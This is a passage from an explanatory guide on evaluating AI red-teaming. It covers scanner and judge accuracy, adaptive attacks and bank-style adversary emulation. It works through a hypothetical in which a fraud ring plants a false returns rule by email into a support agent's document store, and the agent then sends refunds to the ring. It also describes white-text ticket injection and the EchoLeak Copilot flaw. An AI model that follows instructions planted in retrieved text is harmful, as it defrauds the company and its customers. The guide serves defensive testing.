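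The four scanners also gave very different pictures of the same model. These are their results for jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Scanner (2024 versions) | Prompts | Reported attack success rate | Judge's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

Judge error can't explain a gap between 8% and 55%. The scanners used different prompts, so each was in effect a different test. A success rate is close to meaningless without the tool's name and version, and so is a comparison of two products tested with different tools.

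These figures are out of date. Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and both tools have changed a great deal since. Microsoft has since published measurements of PyRIT's judges, which is unusual and to its credit. Song (2026) reports in *Scoring Scorers* that the PyRIT team kept noticing the same mistakes in practice. The judges flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and passed harmful ones that contained polite disclaimers. The team spent months collecting several hundred examples that people had graded, then ran the judges on them.

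Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* shows some of the results. All three judges below used GPT-4o, with different instructions:

| How the judge decides | Verdicts that matched people's | Flagged replies that were real successes | Real successes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts anything except a refusal as a success | 83% | 76% | 96% |
| Asks whether the reply met the attacker's goal (best version shown) | 81% | 89% | 70% |
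| Asks whether the reply met the attacker's goal (weaker version) | 74% | 87% | 55% |

The first judge rarely misses a successful attack but raises many false alarms. The third misses almost half of the successful attacks, so a scan that uses it could produce a reassuring report on a system with a serious problem.

False alarms matter more in a real scan than the table suggests. The figures imply that about 48% of the graded replies were real successes, and that the second judge wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. If a scan of a fairly safe system collected 1,000 replies, of which 20 were real successes, the second judge would catch 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 82 others. The reported attack success rate would be nearly 10%, when the true rate is 2%. With the first judge, it would be about 30%. Real scans probably do somewhat better, because many harmless replies are blunt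 refusals that are easy to judge. Even so, someone should read every flagged reply and a sample of the rest before anyone quotes the rate.

Judges that grade how harmful a reply is, rather than whether the attack succeeded, are more accurate on some subjects than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Microsoft's GPT-4o judge differed from human graders by an average of 0.16 for violent content and 0.34 for content about software exploits. An error of 0.34 can move a finding from "critical" to "medium".

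A newer model may well judge better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a provider can't assume so. As Song explains, changing the model, the instructions or the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) can change a judge's accuracy, so PyRIT treats each combination as a separate judge with its own record. If someone has measured a combination's accuracy, PyRIT's scanner now prints it next to the attack results. Buyers of paid scans should ask for this figure too.

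### Old prompts, single turns and missing tools

Even with a perfect judge, a scan isn't useful if it sends the wrong attacks. Published prompts become less useful over time because the companies that train models can read them too. Derczynski and colleagues pointed out that developers update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next, and that defenders can score well against known attacks without becoming safer against new ones. If a model refuses every prompt in a well-known collection, the scan can't show whether it has learned general caution or only to refuse those prompts.

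Many scans also treat each prompt as a separate conversation, so they can miss attacks that start with an innocent request and ask for a little more each time. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth, and recommends testing single messages and long exchanges separately. Evidence from the 2024 comparison is mixed. PyRIT's success rate rose from 9% with single prompts to 45% with conversations against GPT-4o, but fell from 30% to 19% against Mistral Small. Each model had only 20 conversation tests, so neither change deserves much weight. The advice still makes sense for the support agent, since a customer can keep an email thread going for days. Both garak and PyRIT now support multi-turn attacks, so providers don't have to limit their tests to single prompts.

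The most serious gap in a text-only scan of an agent is tool use, because the scan records only what the agent says it did. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined an earlier version of PyRIT and found that it could test what a model wrote about using a tool but couldn't observe the tool being used. If an attack from PyRIT led an agent to make a payment, PyRIT would record the agent's message but not the payment. To detect the payment, the tester has to connect PyRIT to the agent's own logs or to a simulated payment system.

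garak has a newer probe designed for agents, Agent Breaker. It can ask the target which tools it has, look for weaknesses in each, and make up to five attempts per tool by default, learning from each failure. However, the documentation for garak shows that the probe is switched off unless the tester turns it on, and its judge is a language model that reads the agent's replies. An agent might write "I have refunded your order" without doing so. It might also issue the refund and then write something harmless.

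OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking directly whether the system took a harmful action. In one of its examples, the tester submits a support ticket with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, then checks whether the agent retrieved a password and sent it outside the company. The guide also suggests testing the tools without the model. The retailer could send its refund function a request for $201 and check whether the function rejects it. If the $200 limit appears only in the system prompt, an attacker who can change the model's behaviour can get past it, and refusals in a chat window would not reveal that weakness.

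### What a compliance label means

Labels from OWASP or NIST make a scan report look official, but software usually attaches them by rule, and they can be wrong. For example, the documentation for garak's Agent Breaker probe links to the risk of giving an agent too much power, which is number 6 in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. But the probe is labeled with numbers 1, 7 and 8. Number 8 was the entry for excessive power in the previous edition. In the 2025 edition, it covers weaknesses in the databases used for document retrieval, and number 7 covers leaked system prompts. A buyer who checks the labels against the current list will look for tool abuse in the wrong places.

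Even a correctly labeled test may cover only part of a risk. OWASP's first entry, prompt injection, includes both direct and indirect attacks. A provider could type a hundred direct attacks into a chat window, see them all fail, and mark "prompt injection" as passed without trying any indirect ones, which are the real risk to the support agent. This is presumably why OWASP AI Exchange recommends that reports list untested threat categories and treat those gaps as findings.

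### An AI agent that runs the scan

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a platform that automates nearly all of these steps. All three work for Dreadnode, which built the platform and which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy. An operator types a goal in plain English, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, writes the code, runs it and produces a report. The agent can draw on more than 45 attack methods, 450 transformations and 130 judges.

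The demonstration targeted Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025. The agent had 68 goals, all involving harmful or biased content. It used three attack methods, each of which revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, and five settings for transforming the prompts, one of which left them unchanged. The run included 674 attacks and 7,727 attempts. It took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code.

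The headline attack success rate was 85%, which matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. The same results table classifies 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 (37.5%) as refusals. Jailbreaks and partial successes total only 421, so at least 152 of the findings must be attacks that the table also counts as refusals. The table lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, which are very probably the same ones. Counting only full jailbreaks and partial successes lowers the success rate to about 62%, which is still a poor result for Llama Scout.

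There are other reasons for caution. The same language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them, and the paper reports no comparison of its verdicts with human judgments. One finding of "high" severity was a job advertisement with gendered wording, which a buyer might not want counted together with working ransomware. The platform assigned OWASP and NIST labels according to the type of goal and attack, with no human review. Dheekonda and colleagues claim to reduce weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time experts doing the same job by hand. They admit that automated judges are fallible and that they didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

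Still, the demonstration shows that a wide and fairly varied scan has become quick and easy to run. It is weaker evidence about systems like the retailer's, because it tested only what a model would write, although the platform also offers attacks on tools and on groups of agents.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target and its defences behave. Several experiments suggest how much a fixed set of prompts can miss.

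*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST), describes tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks, such as handling email, in which the data contains instructions meant to divert the agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks against this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. Trying attacks 25 times instead of once also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A scan that tried each of the older attacks once would have made the agent look several times safer than it was.

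In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human ingenuity, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which the human attackers beat every defence they faced. The researchers had a lot of skill and computing power, so their results are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than to what a typical refund thief will do.

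A much larger contest tested agents instead of defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 realistic situations. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or only about one in 30. But when the researchers turned the best attacks into a test set, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others too, so scanning with a library of *recent* attacks from skilled people can be useful even against a system those people have never seen.

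People don't always beat software, either. Dheekonda and colleagues cite *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), an analysis of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Pearce and Landers also worked on that paper, and Dreadnode sells automation. The participants chose their own methods, so those who automated may have been better attackers. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a human tester typing prompts is automatically better than a program. The advantage in the other experiments came from adapting to the target, which both people and software can do.

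People seem to add most when deciding what to attack. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a paper by its AI red team. The team recommended starting from what a system can do and where people use it, and found that simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones. It used automation to cover more ground but still relied on people for judgement, subject expertise and cultural knowledge. In one case, testers found that an outdated component in a video-processing application allowed an attacker to reach the company's internal network, a flaw that running a library of jailbreaks would not have revealed. The paper is the company's account of its own work and has no control group, so it shows what the team found useful but not how much each practice helped.

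All these experiments used models that are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to models on sale in late 2026, which may resist the same attacks much better. But attackers have better models too, and the reason for the gap hasn't changed. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, an attacker adapts when the target improves.

### A scan of the support agent

Suppose the retailer buys a scan of its support agent. Customers reach the agent only by email, so the retailer's developers set up a private chat window for the provider. The window uses the agent's model and system prompt but isn't connected to the document search or the tools, to avoid accidents. The provider sends 520 stock prompts, one at a time. They come from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of harmful requests. The judge finds no harmful replies, so the provider reports an attack success rate of 0%.

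This is a clean result, meaning a test that reports no successful attack. It is mildly good news, because the model probably won't embarrass the retailer by answering crude requests for dangerous instructions. Even for such requests, though, zero in 520 doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, and a weak judge could have missed a successful attack.

The larger problem is that the scan hardly touched the support agent:

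| Part of the system | What happened in the scan | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The provider sent none | Instructions hidden in a message or attachment could redirect the agent |
| Internal documents | The search was disconnected | Someone could plant a false returns policy |
| Order lookup | The tool was disconnected | The agent could send one customer's address to another |
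| Refunds | The agent had no way to issue any | The agent could pay the wrong person, or pay twice |
| Long exchanges | Every prompt started a new conversation | A fraudster could wear the agent down over several emails |
| Fraud desk | Staff had nothing to notice | A series of false refunds could go unreported |

The prompts were also a poor match for the threat. Many AdvBench prompts request malware, dangerous instructions and similar material, which wouldn't help someone trying to steal refunds. If the retailer tells its customers that the agent "withstood 520 attacks", the claim will badly mislead them even though the number is accurate.

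The retailer could get a far more useful scan from the same software by making a copy of the whole system, with invented customers and a refund function that records payments without sending any. The provider could then deliver attacks as emails and planted documents, repeat each one several times, and judge success by the recorded payments. Any failures it found would be ones the retailer cares about. This would take more preparation than opening a chat window, and it still wouldn't test the fraud desk or imitate a particular criminal.

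### When to buy a scan

Scans are most useful when the buyer wants to know whether something has changed. If the retailer runs the same prompts with the same judge before and after switching to a new model, many of the judge's errors will affect both runs similarly. A jump from 2% to 9% is therefore a good reason to investigate, even if neither figure is accurate. The same reasoning applies to choosing between two models, although the judge may assess responses in one model's style more accurately than in the other's.

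A scan may also be enough for a simple system. If a museum's chatbot has no tools and answers questions about opening hours from public information, the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing reply that someone shares online. A few hundred stock prompts are a reasonable check for that, and paying a team to imitate an organised crime group would be excessive.

A scan of a system like the support agent is useful after a human test as well as before one. The retailer can add the testers' successful attacks to its own library and run them after every change, which keeps the library relevant and shows whether a repaired flaw has come back. A scan is the wrong purchase when the retailer needs to know whether a fraud ring could steal $5,000 without anyone noticing, because a scan does not attempt such a theft.

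## Planning and running an adversary emulation against an AI system

In an adversary emulation, testers attempt the theft that a scan leaves out, while almost everyone at the company works as usual, unaware of the test. This takes far more planning than a scan, but AI testers can borrow most of the plan from banking.

UK financial regulators have run CBEST, a scheme of threat-led penetration tests, since 2014. A regulator usually asks a bank or insurer to undergo the test and oversees it from start to finish. No regulator will ask our retailer to do this, and a full CBEST test would be far too large for one support agent, but the stages also work on a smaller scale. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes a related scheme that financial firms can build into their own testing.

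### How CBEST works

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, four parties take part in an assessment. The regulator oversees it, an intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how, and a testing company carries out the attack. A small control group inside the firm manages the project, and its members are the only staff who know about it. They come from the top of the chain that handles security incidents, so if an employee reports the attack, the report should reach someone who can tell the test from a real attack.

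The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides the work into four phases:

| Phase | Typical length | Main work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | Choose the services to test, form the control group, hire the two companies | An agreed scope |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Study likely attackers and what they could learn about the firm | Attack scenarios and a draft test plan |
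| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Carry out the attack, then assess how well staff detected it and responded | A test report and a separate assessment of the defenders |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Agree on repairs and discuss how the test went | A repair plan |

These figures add up to 34 weeks, but the average project takes 9 to 12 months. Regulators then monitor the repairs for another 6 to 12 months or longer.

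Testers must be able to trace each step of the attack back to a threat in the intelligence report, and from there to a service that matters to the firm. This connection is called the "golden thread". In the retailer's test, a proposal to make the support agent swear at customers would not meet this requirement, because a fraud ring would make no money from it.

CBEST has no pass mark, but it does have rules against rigging the test, because the firm under test hires and pays the testers. The Bank of England expects testers to tell the regulator if a firm keeps its weakest systems out of scope, warns its security staff about the test or pressures the testers for a favourable report. A retailer's testers have no regulator to tell, so the contract should at least let them report directly to someone senior who didn't build the agent.

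OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) divides AI red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of these phases have a counterpart in CBEST. Mapping the attack surface means listing every place where an attacker could get something into the system. For the support agent, this includes the inbox, attachments and any document it might retrieve.

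Persistence deserves its own phase when the target is an AI agent. On an ordinary network, it means keeping access after someone restarts a machine or changes a password, and it often requires malicious software. An attacker may achieve much the same thing by getting one false sentence into the support agent's document collection, because the agent could retrieve that sentence again next month.

### Choosing an attacker

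The intelligence company in a CBEST test writes two reports. One covers the firm as a target, including what it publishes about itself, what it has leaked by accident and which of its systems an outsider can reach. The other covers the motives, resources and habits of people who might attack the firm, and ends with a set of fictional scenarios based on real attacks. The Bank of England wants these scenarios to focus on probable attacks rather than every possible one.

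The intelligence company's researchers have ten weeks and must obey the law, so they can't learn as much as criminals who have all year and ignore it. The firm therefore gives the company information to start with, including an overview of the systems in scope and details of recent incidents. If the researchers find a serious vulnerability, they must report it at once, and the firm may fix it immediately. The testers can later act as if the vulnerability were still there, so reporting it doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

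The retailer could do a modest version of this in a week or two. Its fraud desk's records of disputed refunds would show how much thieves usually ask for and how they get in touch. Its email archive would show whether anyone has already tried to give the agent instructions. If nobody has, the scenario should present prompt injection as a plausible next step for refund thieves, not a known tactic.

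CBEST teams often describe attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. MITRE's companion catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS, has the same layout and adds case studies and techniques such as prompt injection and training-data poisoning.

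ATLAS gives the retailer's security staff and an AI specialist a shared vocabulary, so the report can describe each step in terms that other companies use. It also helps a team notice attack routes it had overlooked. But ATLAS is a catalogue of methods and doesn't show which ones a refund thief would bother with, so a team that worked through every entry would be running a long checklist at the price of an emulation.

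The retailer settles on a refund-fraud ring and writes down what the ring has:

| | The ring in the retailer's test |
|---|---|
| Goal | $5,000 in refunds that belong to other customers, within two weeks, before the fraud desk stops it |
| Access | An ordinary customer account, email, and 40 leaked order numbers |
| Knowledge | The public returns policy and whatever the agent reveals in its replies |
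| Skill | Experienced at fraud and able to use commercial AI models, but unable to find new flaws in software |
| Budget | $500 and two people working part-time |

The skill entry is harder to fill in than it used to be. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UK's financial authorities called the most advanced AI models a step change in capability and told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks. A criminal ring with no programmer or good writer can now get some help with both tasks from an AI subscription. A test plan should therefore give an "unskilled" attacker whatever help an unskilled person could buy in the month of the test.

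The budget keeps testers from using more resources than the adversary would. A ring that hopes to steal $5,000 won't spend $20,000 on computing. The adaptive attacks that beat nearly every published defence came from experts with ample resources, so testers who worked that way would not be emulating the ring.

The Bank of England also requires every CBEST team to discuss attacks by insiders and through suppliers. The retailer discusses both and decides to postpone testing the disgruntled employee scenario to another year. It records that decision so that nobody later assumes the report covers attacks by employees.

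### Rules of engagement

For each step of a CBEST attack, the test plan lists what must be in place beforehand, what the testers are trying to reach (the "flag"), what counts as success and how long the step should take. A flag for the retailer would be an actual payment to the ring's account, because a message promising a payment costs the company nothing.

CBEST tests take place on live systems unless law or ethics prevents it. A scan could run on a copy of the support agent, but no fraud desk would be watching the copy. Live testing can cause damage, so the control group may halt a CBEST test at any time. In some cases the group lets the testers reach a point where they could cause harm, then makes them stop.

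Testers need the owner's permission for every system they attack, or they may be breaking laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act. For AI systems, they may also need to ask the company that supplies the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading suppliers' usage policies often give no protection to security researchers acting in good faith.

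The retailer and its testers might agree on these rules:

- The testers may take refunds only on 40 orders that the control group has created under invented names. The refunds go to an account the retailer controls.
- They may plant false text where the agent will find it, but the text must apply only to a product that appears in those 40 orders. Otherwise, the agent might start using a made-up policy on real customers.
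- They keep a list of everything they plant, and the control group deletes it afterwards.
- They may use two customer accounts, and may not telephone staff or attack suppliers.
- They stop at once if the agent reveals a real customer's details.
- If they have no refund after a week, the control group gives them the system prompt.

The last rule is an example of what CBEST calls de-chaining, or a "leg up": testers who are stuck at one stage get help so that they have time to test the next. The Bank of England requires the report to mention this help. Readers should look for that note, because "the testers stole $2,000" means something different if the retailer first gave them the agent's instructions. The 40 order numbers are also a leg up, since real thieves would have had to buy them.

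### What the testers hear beforehand

The wording of the instructions testers receive before they start can affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, an experiment published in November. They first reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some included no explanation of what would count as harmful.

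The experiment used five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta and other organisations had written for human testers. An AI model wrote nine versions of each set, asking for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets in total. The broadest version might mention only physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the narrowest a particular poison.

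One attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five target models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the replies.

| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| A definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
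| Description of the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% medium, 17.3% narrow |

Adding worked examples made attacks succeed about 1.5 times as often. Definitions seem to have lowered the success rate, perhaps because a formal description of a harm made the attacker model more likely to refuse. The difference between broad and narrow descriptions was larger in some cases than the overall figures suggest. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks seeking physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were broad and 5.3% when they named a specific danger. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions worked best on average.

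Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model, so the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. Neither effect was very large. All the factors in the statistical model, including the target, together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

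The results on examples and definitions are also weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues compared five sets of instructions that happened to include or lack them, instead of adding or removing them, and the sets differed in other ways. The results on the kind of harm and the level of detail are firmer because the researchers varied those deliberately. They also reproduced the main findings with a leading commercial model as attacker and as target. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on human testers, who may respond to instructions differently than a language model does.

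A simple precaution for the retailer is to write two briefings. One pair of testers could receive only the goal and the limits, while another pair also reads the fraud desk's old cases. The report should include both briefings, because readers can't interpret a lack of findings without knowing what the testers were looking for.

### The ring's attack

Two features of the support agent matter here, and both were reasonable choices when they were made. The retailer adds closed email conversations to the document collection so that the agent can see how it handled similar cases. The refund function lets the agent choose who gets the money, because gift recipients sometimes return items.

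On the first day, the testers email a routine question about gift returns, followed by a paragraph that reads like an internal returns rule. The agent answers the question and closes the conversation. That night, the retailer's software files the whole exchange, including the false rule, in the same collection as the real returns policy.

On the third day, the testers ask for a refund on one of the leaked order numbers, saying it was a gift. The agent asks for the buyer's postcode, which they don't have. They study the reply and send a new message with a revised rule. On the fifth day, they ask again. The search software finds the false rule because it closely resembles the request, and passes it to the model with the genuine policy. The model looks up the order, calls the refund function and sends $180 to the ring.

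| Step | What happens | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Message | An email carries a false returns rule | Support staff, if they read a sample of the agent's conversations |
| Filing | Software adds the email to the document collection | An employee in charge of the collection, if new files needed approval |
| Retrieval | The search returns the false rule as though it were policy | Anyone reviewing a log of the passages behind each refund |
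| Tool call | The model asks to pay someone other than the buyer | The fraud desk, if such requests triggered an alert |
| Loss | $180 leaves the company, again and again | The fraud desk, from a pattern of refunds, or a puzzled customer |

Each payment is below the agent's $200 limit, and a judge that read only the agent's replies would see a polite assistant helping with gift returns.

The ring is invented, but the example resembles real cases. CSET's hijacked email assistant came from a real red-teaming exercise. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could retrieve the message, follow the instructions and leak company data, without the employee clicking on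 anything.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and said no customers had been affected. The case therefore shows that an email could lead, through retrieved text, to a harmful result in a widely used product, but not that criminals had used this path. EchoLeak also exposed data, whereas the ring wants money. The last two steps of the ring's attack depend on how a particular company pays refunds.

### Detection and response

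Over five days, the ring collects 11 refunds, worth $1,980. On the tenth day, an analyst on the fraud desk reads a weekly summary, sees an account with 11 refunds and no purchases, and freezes it. The next day, the testers send a request from their second account and get another $180 because the false rule is still in the document collection. The control group has seen enough and ends the test, with refunds totaling $2,160.

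The ring reached less than half of its goal. The analyst was alert and acted quickly, but only after money had been leaving for five days, and freezing the account did not fix the cause. The retailer could truthfully announce that its staff had stopped a simulated fraud, but that would be a generous account.

The testers should record this as a timeline showing when they planted the first text, when the first payment went out, when the first alert fired, when someone first looked at it, and when the attack would no longer have worked. In CBEST, the testers assess detection and response separately from the attack, and interview the security staff afterwards. Interviews can bring out details missing from the logs. For instance, the retailer's analyst might say that the summary listed refunds but didn't indicate why the agent had granted them.

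Banks have trouble with detection as well. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* collects the findings of 13 tests, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. Some firms had poorly tuned alarms and missed the early stages of an attack. Others had helpdesks that did little or nothing to check callers' identities. An AI support agent is a kind of helpdesk, and the retailer's agent paid a stranger because it followed instructions in the stranger's own email.

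The 40 buyers in the test don't exist, so none of them can write in to ask why someone else received their refund. Real victims might have done so and exposed the ring sooner. The control group could play a few of the buyers, provided it decided in advance how quickly they would complain.

### Debrief, repair and retest

At the end of a CBEST test, everyone meets to review how far each attack got. The testers also give an opinion on what they could have done with more time and money, because real criminals don't have to stop after 14 weeks. The retailer's testers would probably say that the ring could have reached $5,000 by spreading its requests over several accounts. This informed guess belongs in the report if it is labeled as an opinion.

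Once secrecy no longer matters, the testers can repeat the attack one step at a time in front of the fraud desk and the developers. Security people call this purple teaming because it combines the attacking red team with the defending blue team. It's often the developers' best chance to see what an attacker can do with their agent.

The retailer decides on five repairs:

1. The refund function will pay only the card or account that paid for the order. Gift returns will go to a person.
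2. The software will stop filing customers' emails alongside company policy.
3. The fraud desk will get an alert when the agent asks to pay anyone but the buyer.
4. Each refund record will include the passages that the agent retrieved.
5. A filter will look for instructions in incoming email.

The first repair is by far the strongest, because ordinary code enforces it and nothing written in an email can override that code. The filter is the weakest. It will stop some attacks and make others harder, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through.

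The retailer still has to check the repairs. The Bank of England wants firms to establish that repairs work in practice, not just that they have been made. The testers should send the same email many times rather than once, with different wording, because a model's behaviour varies. An attack that used to work three times in ten would fail three times in a row about a third of the time even if the repair did nothing. The testers should also call the refund function directly with the wrong payee.

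### Is this a job for AI testers or for hackers?

Only one of the retailer's five repairs, the filter, is meant to protect the model from hostile text. The other four change the software around the model or help the staff who watch it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teamers tend to concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems, users and organisations around them.

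"Red Teaming AI Red Teaming" proposes testing at two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the model. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system from the first idea to its retirement, and starts by asking whether the job needs AI at all. At the retailer, someone might have asked at the outset why an agent that reads strangers' emails should be able to choose who gets paid. Raising that question in a meeting would have taken a few minutes and been cheaper than an emulation.

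Majumdar and colleagues also dislike treating red teaming as a contest to capture flags. They see it as a way for people from different departments to challenge a plan. Such discussions are useful, but calling them red teaming stretches the term so far that a buyer would struggle to tell whether a provider had delivered any. To capture a flag, testers must at least show that an attack works. A retailer could hold the discussion and also test for working attacks, but call only the test a red-team exercise.

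Their paper is an argument and counts nothing. Sinha and colleagues, who mostly work at Carnegie Mellon University, offer some figures from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security, or "cyber" red teaming. They sorted the papers by the stages of an exercise that each one covered:

| | AI red-team papers (99) | Cyber red-team papers (69) |
|---|---|---|
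| Attacking an AI component | All | None |
| Agreeing on scope and rules beforehand | None | Some |
| Scanning, analysing weaknesses and exploiting ordinary software | None | Some |

The two groups hardly overlapped. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, an article by the security company Adversa AI, adds that 93 of the 99 AI papers in the same review dealt only with attacks typed directly into a model, and that eight reported telling the developer about the flaws. These numbers need some caution because Adversa AI sells AI red teaming, and the article elsewhere puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85%.

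Counts of papers don't measure how common a practice is in paid engagements. Researchers write about what is new, and few journals publish accounts of contract negotiations. Papers may also leave out other planning steps, such as the threat-modelling workshop that starts HackerOne's service. As expected, every paper on AI red teaming described attacks on an AI component. None of the cyber papers did, which is more worrying because companies now connect these components to many of their other systems.

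From this, Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether it runs through a model or a web server. Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, as the filing software and the refund function were. Cyber red teaming also already has threat models, rules of engagement, tools, and procedures for reporting flaws to everyone affected. In their example of what happens without such procedures, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too.

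Other specialists think that AI flaws are different in kind and need their own methods. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* reports a panel discussion on how AI red teaming differs fundamentally from traditional security practice. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* argues that traditional red teaming "is not adequate for AI" and that a wider range of techniques and skills is needed. Some of these specialists want separate bug bounties and flaw-reporting centres for AI. They fear that applying an older field's rules to a young one will hold it back just when it is changing fastest.

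They have good reasons. A programmer can often fix a security hole in ordinary software with a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection. A model can also fail in ways that its makers did not predict and cannot explain. Finally, it can harm its users or the public without harming the company that runs it, and cyber red teams have mostly focused on harm to the company.

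Sinha and colleagues accept nearly all of this but deny that it justifies a separate field. They argue that security people already live with flaws they can't remove. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic across the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and put other defences around the weak part. The retailer's repairs follow the same approach.

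Sinha and her co-author Keltin Grimes work at an institute with a long history in computer security, which may explain why they want AI testing to become part of that field. They are right about the refund ring test, which needed a threat model, secrecy, live systems and a fraud desk, all of which cyber red teams know how to handle. The test also needed someone who realised that a retrieved email could pass for company policy, and that an attack that fails one day may work two days later. A buyer should ask for both kinds of experience on the team. It matters little which one the provider considers a branch of the other.

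The other side has a better case when there is no attacker.

### When an emulation is the wrong test

In a second threat model that CSET gives from a real exercise, a general chatbot offers false legal advice to users who mean no harm. They believe the advice and may be fined for citing false information in court. The testers need a large sample of ordinary questions and a lawyer to mark the answers, because they have no criminal to imitate and no set target to reach. For harm to people's mental health, Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists and protecting the testers from what they may have to read.

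Even when there is a real criminal to emulate, an emulation follows very few paths, so a penetration test is still the better way to get a list of weaknesses. The ring got in by email, and its success is almost no evidence of whether other parts of the system, such as the login page, are secure.

Good intelligence is harder to get than it looks in a test plan. If refund thieves have moved from email to telephone calls, the retailer will have paid to emulate a method they no longer use. Even the firms in the 2025 CBEST tests rated themselves lowest on planning their intelligence work and deciding what they needed from it. The Bank of England thinks this weakness can leave them with intelligence that doesn't match what the business needs to know. A retailer with no intelligence staff will probably rely on its fraud desk, whose staff know only about the thieves they have caught.

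The results also go out of date. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended regular automated testing alongside them. Both points apply even more to an AI agent, since a new model or a few changed sentences in the system prompt can undo a fix.

An emulation costs too much for most small systems. Spending tens of thousands of dollars to prevent a single $5,000 theft makes no sense. The spending is sensible if the method can spread, because 100 rings that each took $5,000 a year would cost the retailer $500,000 a year. The retailer should estimate that potential loss before it hires anyone.

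An adversary emulation will not cover some of the retailer's concerns. For example, the support agent might turn down more refund requests from customers who write poor English. This involves no attack, so the fraud desk would have nothing to catch, and a ring of thieves would not discover the problem because they would write in better English. The retailer could test for it by sending the agent pairs of requests that differ only in fluency and comparing the decisions.

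## Using AI agents to carry out the test

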